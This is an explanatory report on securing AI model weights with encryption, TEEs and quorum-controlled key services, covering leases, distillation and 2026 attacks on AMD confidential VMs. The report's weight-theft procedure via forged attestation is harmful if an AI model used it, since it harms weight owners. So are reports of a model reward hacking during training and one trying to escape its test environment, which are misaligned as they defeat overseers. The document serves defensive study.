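The third location is a TEE, which can generate the key itself and never reveal it to an administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the service as an addition to the TEE that runs the model, so the key need not leave that TEE. One workaround for a TEE without permanent storage is to keep it running continuously with the key in its encrypted memory. If it loses power and no other copy of the key exists, the model is lost unless someone has kept the plaintext weights that the owner was supposed to destroy. Backup TEEs reduce that risk but give an attacker more machines to target.

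A TEE also doesn't determine who may change the list of approved measurements, but the service's code can require several people to approve any change. Outsiders can use the service's measurement to check that it is running that code.

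## How can the key be made to require several parties?

A group can control a key either by dividing it so that nobody holds enough to decrypt anything alone, or by giving each member a vote on what a shielded key service does with it. The mathematics of dividing a key is simple and dates from 1979. It takes more care to specify what the group is approving and to stop a smaller group from changing the rules.

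### Splitting a secret into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's scheme needs only one number per person.

Suppose any k of n people should be able to recover a secret number s. A *dealer*, the person or program that divides the secret, picks a random polynomial of degree k−1 whose constant term is the secret:

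q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

The dealer gives q(1) to the first holder, q(2) to the second, and so on. Only one polynomial of this degree passes through any k points, so k holders can find the polynomial and calculate s = q(0). When k is 2, the polynomial is a straight line, and one holder can't determine it alone because many lines pass through a single point.

The arithmetic is *modulo* a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Take a 2-of-3 scheme with the prime 11 and the secret 7. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, so the line is q(x) = 7 + 3x:

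- Holder 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Holder 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2.
- Holder 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.

Holders 1 and 2 can subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from holder 1's share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 get the same secret. Their shares give a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and subtracting it twice from holder 2's share gives 2 − 2 × 3 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

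Holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 11 possible secrets. The dealer chose the slope at random, so the share makes no secret more likely than any other. Shamir shows that the same holds for any k−1 shares. More computing power would not help an attacker, because those shares don't contain the information. This secrecy depends on using remainders. In ordinary arithmetic, holder 2's share would be 13, which is the secret plus an even number, so the holder would learn that the secret is odd.

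A real data key is a 32-byte number, so it needs a larger prime. The method is the same, and each share is about as long as the key.

Shamir points out that a dealer can issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a new polynomial with the same constant term. A thief who stole one share before the change and another after it can't combine them. The old shares still work with each other, so replacing them protects the key only if enough holders delete theirs. Some people can also hold more shares than others. In Shamir's example of a company that requires three shares to sign a check, the president gets three and can sign alone. A quorum meant to constrain a chief executive can't give that person enough shares to act alone.

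### Three ways to put a quorum in front of a key

The simplest method is to bring k shares together and rebuild the key. In Shamir's example, company executives present magnetic cards to a device that generates a temporary copy of the signing key and later destroys it. Shamir reasoned that the device needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secrets. That is true between uses, but an altered device could keep the key, and its owner could then sign without the executives. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for AI services whose results outsiders can check, reduces this risk by rebuilding a key inside a TEE. The servers that hold the shares release them only after checking the TEE's attestation, and the program wipes the key when it finishes.

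*Threshold decryption* uses the key without rebuilding it. In *Threshold cryptosystems*, Desmedt and Frankel proposed systems in which a group can reuse a shared key because neither the members nor outsiders ever see it. Each holder performs part of the decryption with their own share, and the partial results are combined to produce the decrypted message. The shares from the example above can illustrate a common version, which uses powers of 2 modulo 23. These powers repeat every 11 steps, so they work with shares modulo 11.

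1. The secret, 7, is the private wrapping key. The public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13.
2. The owner wants to wrap a data key, here the number 9. The owner picks a random number, 3, and computes 2³ = 8 and a mask of 13³, which leaves 12. The owner stores the 8 together with the masked data key, 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves 16.
3. Holder 1 raises the 8 to the power of their share, and 8¹⁰ leaves 3. Holder 2 does the same, and 8² leaves 18.
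4. For this pair of holders, the secret is twice the first share minus the second. The mask is therefore 3² ÷ 18, which is 12, because 12 × 18 = 216 leaves 9.
5. Dividing the stored 16 by the mask of 12 gives the data key, 9.

Nobody computed the 7, and neither holder saw the other's share. With realistically large numbers, an eavesdropper could not feasibly work out a share from a partial result. The holders can also generate the key jointly, so that no dealer ever has it.

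This protects only the wrapping key. The data key comes out whole, and anyone who collects k partial results can compute it. Each holder should therefore check the attestation independently and encrypt their partial result so that only the TEE that will run the model can read it. The idea is decades old, but the US standards agency, NIST, is still gathering reference designs. NIST (2026) called for them in January and had reached the third round of preview talks by October, with the full submissions still to come.

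The remaining design keeps the key whole inside a TEE or a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request. The device acts only after receiving k signed approvals. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes Microsoft's general-purpose software for such services, which already runs in some of the company's commercial products. A group of members governs the service, while a separate, untrusted operator runs the machines. The voting rules are in a script called the constitution. Any member can propose an action, the others sign ballots, and the code inside the TEEs counts them. By default an action needs a strict majority, so three of four equal members must agree (Microsoft, *Governance*). The service records every proposal and vote unencrypted in a ledger that outsiders can audit. Microsoft did not build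 the framework for model weights, but a developer could write a key service to run on it.

| Design | Where the whole wrapping key exists | What an attacker must compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the key from shares | In one machine, during each use | k shares, or the machine that rebuilds the key |
| Threshold decryption | Nowhere, if the holders generate it jointly | k shares |
| Key service that counts approvals | In the TEE or security module, all the time | The TEE or security module, or k signing keys |

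In every design the attacker can instead go after the TEE that runs the model, because it has the data key.

Stealing k shares is worse than stealing k signing keys, because a thief with k shares and the wrapped data key can decrypt the model in private. With k signing keys, the thief still has to send a request to the service, which logs it and applies any limits the thief's votes can't change. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the service's TEE can get the key without any votes, while threshold decryption has no such single point to attack.

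### Keeping the key inside the TEE

Unlike shares, votes are compatible with RAND's condition that the key be created inside the TEE and stay there, because a holder's signing key can authorize a release but contains no information about the key that protects the weights.

On a strict reading, RAND's rule also covers the data key, which the key service's TEE sends encrypted to the TEE running the model. Putting the key service in the model's own TEE, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest, avoids this transfer, and the code that counts votes could go there too. An owner with many servers would then have to copy the key between TEEs or encrypt the weights separately for each one.

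A backup of the key can undo this arrangement. Microsoft's framework lets members restart a service after most of its machines have failed. It does this by splitting a wrapping key into n recovery shares, any k of which can rebuild it, and encrypting one share for each member. During a recovery, the members submit their shares and a TEE rebuilds the key. But any k members who have a copy of the ledger could presumably decrypt their shares and rebuild the key on an ordinary computer, without leaving a record. A model owner who copied this feature would no longer meet RAND's condition, and would be relying on the recovery quorum as much as on the everyday one.

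Some designs divide the key among several TEEs instead of among people. *Dstack* (2025), a framework for confidential software containers, assumes that attackers will sometimes break a TEE. It warns that if a root key leaks and nobody can replace it, the system stays vulnerable even after the manufacturer fixes the original flaw. It can optionally split the root key so that no single machine holds all of it. *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (2026), a proposal for digital identity systems, gives each key-service TEE one share and suggests group approval for changes to the code and the rules. Either design forces an attacker to break k TEEs instead of one. This helps less if all the TEEs use the same type of chip, since the same flaw may work on every machine.

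### What an approval should name

A vote to "release the key" is too vague to enforce. The holders should sign a statement that the key service can compare with each request, and the statement needs at least five things:

| The approval names | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The model version, by the hash of its encrypted files | Approval for an old, harmless model also unlocks the newest one |
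| The measurement of the software, and its settings | The host runs a program that exports the weights |
| The machines, by the identity of their chips | Any server with the right type of chip qualifies, wherever it is |
| The number of instances (copies running at once) | One approval starts a thousand copies |
| An expiry date | Approval for a month's trial still works a year later |

The closest thing to this in large-scale use protects users' data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which phones encrypt their data before uploading it. An access policy attached to each upload lists the exact programs allowed to process the data, the order in which they run, the settings that affect privacy, and how many times the system may use the upload. A key service inside a TEE releases keys only to programs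 that match the policy. The phones upload data only if a fingerprint of the policy appears in a public log. A model owner could adopt the same rule by having the loader start only if the approval is in a log that a regulator or board can read, which would make an unrecorded deployment much harder.

If the policy names exact software, the parties must vote often, because each update needs a new approval. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, a new model file or model key also requires a policy change. Google's policies can list several approved versions of a program at once, which allows a gradual changeover. However, each listed version is another program that can get the key to the model weights.

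The machines can be named because each chip has its own certified identity. That identity doesn't show which building the chip is in or who controls the building, so somebody still has to keep track of the hardware.

The number of instances is the hardest item to enforce, because a measurement identifies a program and not a particular copy of it. SGX, Intel's older type of TEE, shields a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. The host can start as many copies of an SGX program as the machine has room for, and if one copy saves a secret to disk, the others can read it. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 published SGX applications and found that 14, including a key-management service, were vulnerable to attacks that use such copies. Three of the 14 had counters that stopped a host from restoring old data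 but not from running a second copy.

The key service can help limit how many copies of a model server run, because each virtual machine generates a fresh key pair at startup. The service can count the key pairs it has answered and refuse the ninth request when the holders approved eight. This works only if the program never saves the data key anywhere that another copy could read it, which reviewers would have to check before approving the program. The service must also detect when an instance has stopped, or replacements for crashed servers would soon use up the limit.

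### Leases, and a key service that is normally offline

Suppose the key holders approve eight instances for a one-month trial. The approval's expiry date only stops new key releases. Servers that have already loaded the weights no longer need the key service, so one that stays switched on could still be answering requests a year later, for users the holders had never heard of.

A lease closes this gap because it expires unless the key service renews it. According to *T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021), the party that grants a lease must treat it as active for at least as long as the holder does. Otherwise, the key service might decide that eight leases had ended and grant eight more while the first eight servers were still running. The paper gives limiting the number of TEEs running at once as one use for leases.

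People can't vote on every renewal, because hourly leases for a month would need 720 votes per instance. Instead, the holders can vote on the outer limits, and the key service can renew leases automatically within them. If the holders later decide to end the trial, the service refuses the next renewals and the last server should stop within an hour. Shorter leases make that decision take effect faster, but they also allow a shorter outage of the key service to shut down every server.

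For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a server has to decrypt the weights, which limits new releases of the key. While the service is offline, an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password can't log in to it. The quorum still matters, because the person who connects the service should not also be able to decide what it releases.

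An offline service can't renew hourly leases, but the work can be divided between two services. The offline service holds the wrapping key and handles new releases, while a small online service holds only a signing key, which it uses to renew leases. An attacker who took over the online service could keep existing instances running but couldn't start a new one or decrypt a stolen file. If each instance's original release also includes a final expiry date, the attacker couldn't keep the instance running past that date.

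### Enforcing a lease on a hostile host

The program inside the TEE has to stop itself when its lease runs out, but the host operator controls almost everything around it. The operator can tamper with the clock, cut the network, restore old copies of the disk or pause the machine.

Clocks are a serious weakness in SGX. Trach and colleagues list ways an operating system can change a clock's value or speed, interrupt the program, or delay the messages it uses to tell the time. Some protocols have groups of TEEs keep time together, but this can let one compromised machine affect the others. In *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) found that one compromised machine running Triad could push the clocks of honest machines arbitrarily far into the future. They also found that an attacker could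 slow the clock on the machine it controlled. This is the greater danger for a lease, because a slow clock extends it, while a fast clock only ends it early.

Confidential virtual machines protect the clock better from the host. Bettinger and colleagues report that Intel TDX detects when the host tries to shift the processor's time counter and returns an error. AMD's SecureTSC feature keeps the counter rising steadily whatever the host does. *TriHaRd* (2025) describes the same protections but notes that whole virtual machines contain more code, which makes them harder to audit.

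The program can time its lease with a steady counter, because it doesn't need to know the date. It can record the counter when it sends a renewal request with a fresh nonce. If the signed reply grants 3,600 seconds, the program counts them from when it sent the request, so a host that delays the reply only shortens the lease. The host can't replay an old reply because the nonce wouldn't match, and if it cuts the network, the model stops when the lease runs out.

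Google's key service records the latest time it has seen and never lets that time go backward, but it gets the time from the untrusted host. Google has a reason to keep the host's clock accurate, because phones stop uploading data if it is badly wrong in either direction. A host that wanted to keep running a model after its lease ended would instead have an incentive to slow the clock. Cheu and colleagues call the expiry of data in Google's system "best-effort" and say that outsiders can't verify it.

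If a server stores a usage limit on its own disk, the host can get around it by restoring an old snapshot. For example, if the disk records that the program has used three of its five permitted starts, the host can restore a copy from before the first one. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is genuine. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) note in *CVM-Store* that confidential virtual machines have no built-in way to tell new data from old, so a trusted party elsewhere has to keep the count. An earlier workaround used SGX counters, but each update took 60 to 250 milliseconds and the counters wore out within days.

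The key service is the natural place to keep the count, provided that nobody can restore an old copy of the service. In Google's design, several TEEs hold the usage records and the decryption keys in one in-memory database, so an operator who restarts the whole group to wipe the records also destroys the keys. Microsoft's framework treats a restarted machine as a new one that has to rejoin and catch up. If the members recover the whole service from a backup, it gets a new identity, so users can see that it may have gone back to an earlier state.

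Pausing is harder to deal with because a paused program can't erase anything. It also can't answer requests, and when it resumes it should detect from the counter that its lease has ended. But a host could freeze a server with the decrypted weights still in its protected memory and wait for somebody to discover a flaw in the chip. The key service would detect only that the server had stopped renewing its lease. The lease doesn't restrict an attacker who gets the data key out of the TEE.

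### Putting the rules under the same lock

A quorum over releases is worthless if one administrator can edit the policy. That administrator could simply approve a program that exports the weights.

The quorum therefore has to approve changes to all of the following:

- the release policy and the list of approved software
- the key service's own code
- the list of key holders
- the number of votes that each action needs
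- the recovery procedure and its threshold

Changing the voting rules has to be at least as hard as taking the action they protect. If four of five key holders must approve a release but any three can amend the rules, three holders can lower the release threshold to three and then release the key. If three holders can also add members, they can instead add an ally who supplies the fourth vote.

Microsoft's framework can support suitable rules, but its defaults would need changing. Members vote on approved code, new members, the recovery threshold and the constitution itself, and different actions can require different numbers of votes. By default, a strict majority decides everything, including amendments to the constitution. According to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*, the recovery threshold defaults to the total number of members, so losing a single share would block recovery.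 NVIDIA's architecture gives the model provider control of both the key policy and the approved measurements. This keeps them out of the hands of the customer who hosts the model, but a quorum meant to restrain the provider's own leaders would have to take over both.

Removing software from the approved list should be easier than adding it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can run a retired version of the program with a known flaw, pass attestation, and use the flaw to reach the weights. If it takes four votes to add a program, one or two could be enough to remove it. Adding should require more votes because a mistake there can give away the model for good, while wrongly removing a program only stops some servers for a while.

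Removing a key holder is also easier with votes than with shares. With votes, the service deletes the person's public key, and their signature stops counting. With shares, a former holder keeps a working piece of the key unless the others replace their shares and delete the old ones.

Whoever starts the key service supplies the first list of holders and the first constitution before any vote takes place, and could add a spare holder or a lower threshold for emergencies. Each holder should therefore check the service's attestation and read its starting rules before the owner wraps the data key.

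## Which unauthorized copies would this stop?

Even if the shielded hardware leaked nothing and the key holders refused every improper request, the lock (the encrypted weights, the key service and its quorum) would stop only some unauthorized copies. Much depends on whether a person gets the weights before or after they are encrypted.

| Case | Does the lock stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes encrypted files from a storage bucket | Yes, while the key stays secret | The files and the wrapped data key are useless without the wrapping key |
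| Someone finds a forgotten backup | Only if it dates from after encryption | A backup of unencrypted weights needs no key |
| A host operator copies a running machine's memory | Yes | The processor encrypts its memory, and the GPU blocks the host from reading the weights |
| An administrator starts an extra instance on approved hardware | Only if the approval limits the number of instances | The extra server passes attestation like the others |
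| A researcher keeps a copy used for fine-tuning | Usually not | Researchers normally work with unencrypted weights |
| An engineer keeps a checkpoint (a saved snapshot from training) that predates encryption | No | The lock never applied to that file |
| An authorized user puts an approved instance to a forbidden use | Only if the approved software blocks that use | The key service released the key properly, and nobody copied anything |

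Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise owners to log every use of the key service, so an administrator who starts an extra instance should leave a trace even if the approval sets no limit on instances. The log offers little protection against a chief executive who controls who can read it.

The lock can also block some forbidden uses. The owner can build a request filter into the measured program, so that an operator who removes the filter can't get the key after the next restart. But the filter stops only requests it can identify as forbidden. For example, a request to sort ten thousand messages by the sender's opinion of the government looks much the same whether it comes from a pollster or from a minister looking for critics.

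### Copies made before encryption

The largest gap is during model development. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers only running a finished model, not training, fine-tuning or research on a model's internals. By the time the design applies, the weights have normally existed in plaintext on many machines for months, and engineers have saved them many times.

Developers save checkpoints partly so that they can undo training that goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February and went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored its work. A checkpoint from late in training can be very close to the finished model. Someone who keeps one has most of what the encryption is supposed to protect, and encrypting the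 final version later doesn't affect the file they already have.

Research creates more copies. In the same post, Anthropic reports that it deliberately trained one of its larger models on 80 flawed training environments to see what would happen. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Such experiments need weights that researchers can change, and they produce new weights that may be more dangerous than the originals. An approval tied to the original model's hash doesn't cover the new version, and until someone encrypts that version separately, a stolen copy of it would be usable.

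A chief executive who wants an unrecorded deployment could have an engineer save a copy of a checkpoint before it is encrypted. Running that copy would not require a key, so the key service would receive no request and its log would show nothing unusual.

### Destroying the plaintext

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two remedies. The first is to train on ordinary servers with tighter security, then encrypt the finished weights and immediately destroy the unencrypted ones. Developers can tighten security with familiar methods. Anthropic, for example, says that since April 2026 it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

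Destroying a file is harder than deleting it. The July draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) explains that a drive may have more physical storage than its user can reach. In its example, a 1,024-gigabyte drive makes only 900 gigabytes available but may store user data anywhere on it. Overwriting the visible 900 gigabytes can leave pieces of the old data behind. The problem is worse with cloud storage because the customer has no direct access to the drives.

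The draft describes an alternative called *cryptographic erase*. The owner encrypts everything before it reaches the drive and later destroys the key, which can take a fraction of a second and leaves only scrambled data. NIST notes that this may be the only workable option in the cloud. It also warns against relying on the method if anyone stored sensitive data on the drive before turning encryption on, or if nobody knows whether that happened. A developer who may want to destroy checkpoints later should therefore encrypt its training storage from the first day. This is ordinary disk encryption, and it doesn't hide the weights from the people running the training.

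This remedy changes little for researchers during training. They can still inspect the model, save checkpoints and return to earlier versions. After training, they lose their plaintext copies. To compare the finished model with an early checkpoint, they have to use an encrypted copy of the checkpoint and software that the key service accepts. For the remedy to work, the owner also can't keep a plaintext copy for emergencies.

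Destruction works only on copies that people know about and are willing to give up. An outside key holder can watch an engineer erase a storage system but can't confirm that nobody copied a checkpoint from it in the preceding months. Destruction does leave less for a later thief to steal, but a chief executive can defeat it by telling one engineer to keep a copy.

### Training inside a TEE

The second remedy is to do all of the model's training inside a TEE, which encrypts the weights before they leave. For models that need RAND's two highest security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the owner may want to keep the weights confidential from the start of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage. If only the last stage happens inside the TEE, an unencrypted model from the earlier stage remains outside, and a leader could have someone finish it separately for a fraction of the original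 cost. If all training happens inside it, a leader would have to order a second complete training run, which is far harder to hide than copying a file.

Some evidence shows that the hardware can do this on a small scale. Asad and Grunseid trained models with 41 billion and about 43 billion parameters on a confidential server with eight B200 GPUs, and the protection slowed training by roughly 10 to 13%. A frontier model needs many such servers working together. They did not test that, and current hardware makes it awkward. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Confidential mode blocks that route, so data has to pass through the main processors of both machines and over the slow encrypted links to their GPUs. A new standard for attaching devices to confidential virtual machines could restore the direct route, but the equipment they tested did not yet support it.

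Engineers would also lose some of their tools. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler, which shows how a GPU spends its time, turns off GPU tracing in confidential mode. The hardware also restricts precise timers. Both restrictions are deliberate, because detailed measurements can reveal information about protected data. To trace individual commands, Asad and Grunseid had to run the GPUs in a debug mode, and a carefully configured key service should refuse to release keys to GPUs in that mode. Engineers could do much of this work outside the TEE on a model of the same shape with random weights, since speed depends mainly on the shape, but they couldn't use that model to find out why the real one had started to malfunction.

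That kind of research is the hardest to fit inside a TEE. Anthropic has been studying its models' behavior in several security incidents by rerunning the models with small changes to their surroundings and inspecting their internal states. The TEE could run approved analysis programs and return the results, but those results could leak the weights, because a program that can print any internal number can print every weight.

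Limiting the volume of output would help. At one gigabyte a day, copying out a model the size of Kimi K3, a 1.56-terabyte download, would take more than four years. The limit has to apply to the whole organization, because 100 colluding researchers with a daily gigabyte each could do it in 16 days. But a gigabyte is very little for this work. If a network has 100 layers and each passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording them all produces two megabytes per token, so the daily limit would cover 500 tokens, less than a page of text. Researchers would have to do most of their analysis inside the TEE and take out only summaries and charts. Following up an unexpected result would be slower, since each new question might need another approved program.

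RAND points out that most uses of weights don't require unrestricted access to all of them. Someone testing a model's answers only needs to send it questions. Restricting access would mainly burden the smaller group that trains models or studies their internals, which includes many of the people looking for dangerous behavior.

Reviewers could become another bottleneck. Training code changes often, and each change to a measured program requires a new approval. In spring 2026, flawed training environments were already appearing at Anthropic faster than the company could filter or fix them, and it froze all changes for about a month to rebuild the system. Reviewers could reduce their load by approving a fixed program that handles the weights and their encryption, and letting researchers change the training tasks freely. They would then have to make sure no task could make the program write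 out the weights.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

A thief can still copy weights that are already encrypted and decrypt them later if the key is exposed. Suppose someone copies the encrypted weights from a storage bucket in 2026, along with the wrapped data key stored beside them. The thief can't decrypt the weights at that point. But if somebody breaches the key service in 2031 and the old wrapping key is still there, the thief can unwrap the data key and run the model. The security of the 2026 copy therefore depends on how well people guard the wrapping key for years, even after the owner may have lost interest in the model.

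Key rotation, the routine replacement of keys, doesn't solve this. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, keeps every previous version of a rotated key so that old files remain readable, and deletes them only when the customer deletes the key altogether. For this reason, it advises customers not to rotate keys unless a rule requires it. Encrypting the whole model again with a new key doesn't help either, because the old key still decrypts the thief's copy.

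Destroying the old key does help if the owner does it before anyone obtains the key. The owner first encrypts the model again under new keys and moves its servers to the new version, then destroys every copy of the old wrapping key and the old data key. A later breach of the key service then can't expose the old keys. This is cryptographic erase applied to files someone else holds. NIST advises against trusting the method when backups or escrow (copies of a key left with another party) exist, unless the organization is highly confident about how others have stored and managed them. Recovery shares, which let a quorum of holders rebuild the key, count as such copies. An owner who gave shares to five people in case of a disaster has to have enough shares destroyed to make recovery impossible.

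Giving each model version its own wrapping key also helps. If one key protects ten models, the owner can't destroy it to disable one without first rewrapping the other nine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend against using one key for too many copies because a single compromise would expose them all.

Destroying keys can't protect the weights if someone later breaks the encryption itself. Cryptographers expect AES with 256-bit keys to withstand quantum computers, but a large enough quantum computer would break the older kinds of public-key encryption that many systems still use. The key service uses public-key encryption to send the data key to each server, and the host operator relays the message. The host could store the encrypted weights and one such message until a quantum computer can decrypt the message and recover the data key. The owner can prevent this by switching to quantum-resistant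 encryption for these messages before the host records any.

### Imitations and public models

A rival can also copy many of a model's abilities without obtaining its files. In *distillation*, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model on them. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One of the three was Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3.

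Encryption does not prevent distillation, which trains another model on the original's answers, because the service exists to deliver those answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who obtained a model's hidden reasoning, the working it does before it answers, by manipulating their interactions with it. They did not break any encryption or get into a database.

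The effective defenses operate where users send requests. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports tests in which Anthropic trained imitator models on the reasoning of its Claude Opus 4.8 model. An imitator scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, when trained on the full reasoning, and 71.8% when trained only on summaries of it. Hiding the full reasoning therefore weakens an imitator but still leaves a capable model. Anthropic also blocks attempts to extract the reasoning and closes the accounts responsible. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that its new methods have cut the amount of data imitators collect by 90 to 99%.

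Running a locked model on a customer's own servers could make these defenses harder to operate. In the arrangement NVIDIA describes, the developer has no access to the customer's logs. This protects the customer's data but also keeps the developer from seeing a customer ask millions of suspiciously systematic questions. The developer could have the measured program limit requests and withhold the model's reasoning, but would have to set those rules before delivery or ask for approval of an update.

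Rivals can also learn how a developer trained its model. According to a later RAND report, this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Someone who learned enough could train a comparable model without the original weights, although they would still need the data and computing power.

Encryption can't stop people from using a model whose weights are already public. RAND excludes such models from its study because securing particular copies no longer has any value. If Moonshot AI encrypted its copy of Kimi K3, everyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. A company that privately fine-tunes Kimi K3 can still protect its version, but a thief who fails to get that version can start from the same public weights and would lack only what the company's training added.

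## Can someone who controls the server's software get the weights out?

A host operator controls two kinds of software that an ordinary virtual machine has to trust. The *hypervisor* starts virtual machines and divides the processor and memory among them. The *firmware*, also called the BIOS or UEFI, starts the server and sets up its hardware. A TEE should keep its secrets even when both are malicious. According to *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, the promise is that no software outside a confidential virtual machine, including the hypervisor and firmware, can access its code or data.

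In 2026 researchers published at least seven attacks that broke this promise on AMD's server processors without physical tampering. All were laboratory demonstrations on test machines. The attacks matter for locked models because the lock is supposed to stop the host operator, among others.

### How the attacks work

AMD's technology, SEV-SNP, relies on a small security processor inside the main chip. When the server starts, the security processor sets up a table listing the owner of every page of memory and the kinds of access allowed. The hardware checks this table on every access and stops the hypervisor from changing protected pages. An attacker who can corrupt the table during startup defeats much of the protection before any virtual machine exists.

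*Fabricked*, which became public in April, does this by redirecting traffic inside the chip. An AMD server chip is several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, and the motherboard maker's firmware sets some of the network's routes. Schlüter and colleagues found that malicious firmware could send the security processor's writes to a device instead of to memory. The writes never reached the table, but startup finished normally. The attacker could then read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, the attack succeeded every time.

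*Mior*, published in November, corrupts the same table through a different flaw. Its developers at ETH Zurich believe that the security processor reads values back to check them, so they sent the writes to a graphics card that could return the expected values. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that reading and changing memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card, but an AI server already has several GPUs. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, classifies the attack as software-only.

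XCA's *BreakFAST* (May 2026) describes an attack that requires control of only the hypervisor. The security processor can change settings that the hypervisor can't, such as those that protect memory from attached devices. In the attack, the hypervisor redirects the security processor's ordinary memory writes so that they change these settings. The researchers used this to forge attestations and to turn on debug mode for a virtual machine that was supposed to prohibit it.

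*StackWarp*, from January, corrupts a running program's stack pointer, the register that tells the program where to find its working data, including where to continue after finishing a subroutine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the flaw to an internal setting that the hypervisor should not have been able to change. Changing it can shift the stack pointer of a virtual machine on the same processor core. *New StackWarp Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors* reports that researchers used the attack to reconstruct a private encryption key and run their own code in the virtual machine's operating system kernel.

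*Skyfall*, published with Mior, reads data that a virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key this way. They modified the test machine to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They note that a hypervisor could instead advance an unmodified machine in tiny steps until the key reached the registers.

AMD's server chips are called EPYC, and their core designs are numbered from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Only Zen 3 and later support SEV-SNP.

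| Attack | What the attacker must control | Processors | Demonstrated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January) | Hypervisor | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Runs code inside the virtual machine |
| Fabricked (April) | Hypervisor and firmware | Zen 5; AMD also issued a fix for Zen 3 | Reads and changes memory; forges attestations |
| BreakFAST (May) | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 tested | Enables debug mode; forges attestations |
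| Mior (November) | Hypervisor, firmware and an attached device | Zen 5 tested; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Reads and changes memory; forges attestations |
| Skyfall (November) | Hypervisor | EPYC server chips | Recovers register contents and a disk-encryption key |

*StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), written for the institute where researchers found the flaw, reports that it also affects Zen 1 and Zen 2. AMD lists its server chips from those generations as unaffected. The disagreement doesn't matter for a model locked with SEV-SNP, because neither generation supports SEV-SNP.

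XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports another attack, which gives a hypervisor read and write access inside a virtual machine that has passed attestation. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* appears to describe the same flaw and covers the two newest EPYC generations. AMD emphasizes that the attack depends on precise timing.

### Reading the memory or tricking the key service

An attacker who can read a virtual machine's memory can get the model on that machine. The encrypted weights are already on the host's disks, so the attacker only has to copy the 32-byte data key out of memory, rather than a terabyte of weights.

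Wiping the data key once the weights are decrypted gives an attacker fewer chances to steal them, but it doesn't prevent theft. In NVIDIA's current design, the decrypted weights pass through the virtual machine's memory on their way to the GPU. An attacker who can change that memory later could alter the program that controls the GPU so that it copies the weights back from the GPU.

To steal a model by reading memory, an attacker needs a machine that has already received the key from the key service. Forging an attestation removes that requirement. In one of the Mior tests, the researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the security processor then signed attestations that described the harmless software.

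A host operator could use the same trick against a locked model:

1. The operator writes a program that saves decrypted weights to a disk.
2. The attack makes the hardware report the measurement of the approved loader instead.
3. The key service checks the signature, finds the measurement on its list, and encrypts the data key for the malicious program.
4. The malicious program decrypts the weights and saves them.

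The key service would have followed its policy at every step. The operator could also request keys for models that had never run on that server, as long as those models' policies accepted the server's chip.

A quorum offers little protection here, because the key holders approve a measurement and the forged attestation contains that measurement. If they approved only eight instances and all eight are running, the service should refuse a ninth. But the operator could shut down one of the eight and replace it with the malicious program, which would look like a routine restart in the log.

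### Extracting the root seed from a Milan chip

A firmware update protects the weights only if the key service can distinguish an updated server from an outdated one. AMD addresses this with an attestation key that changes with the version of the security-critical software.

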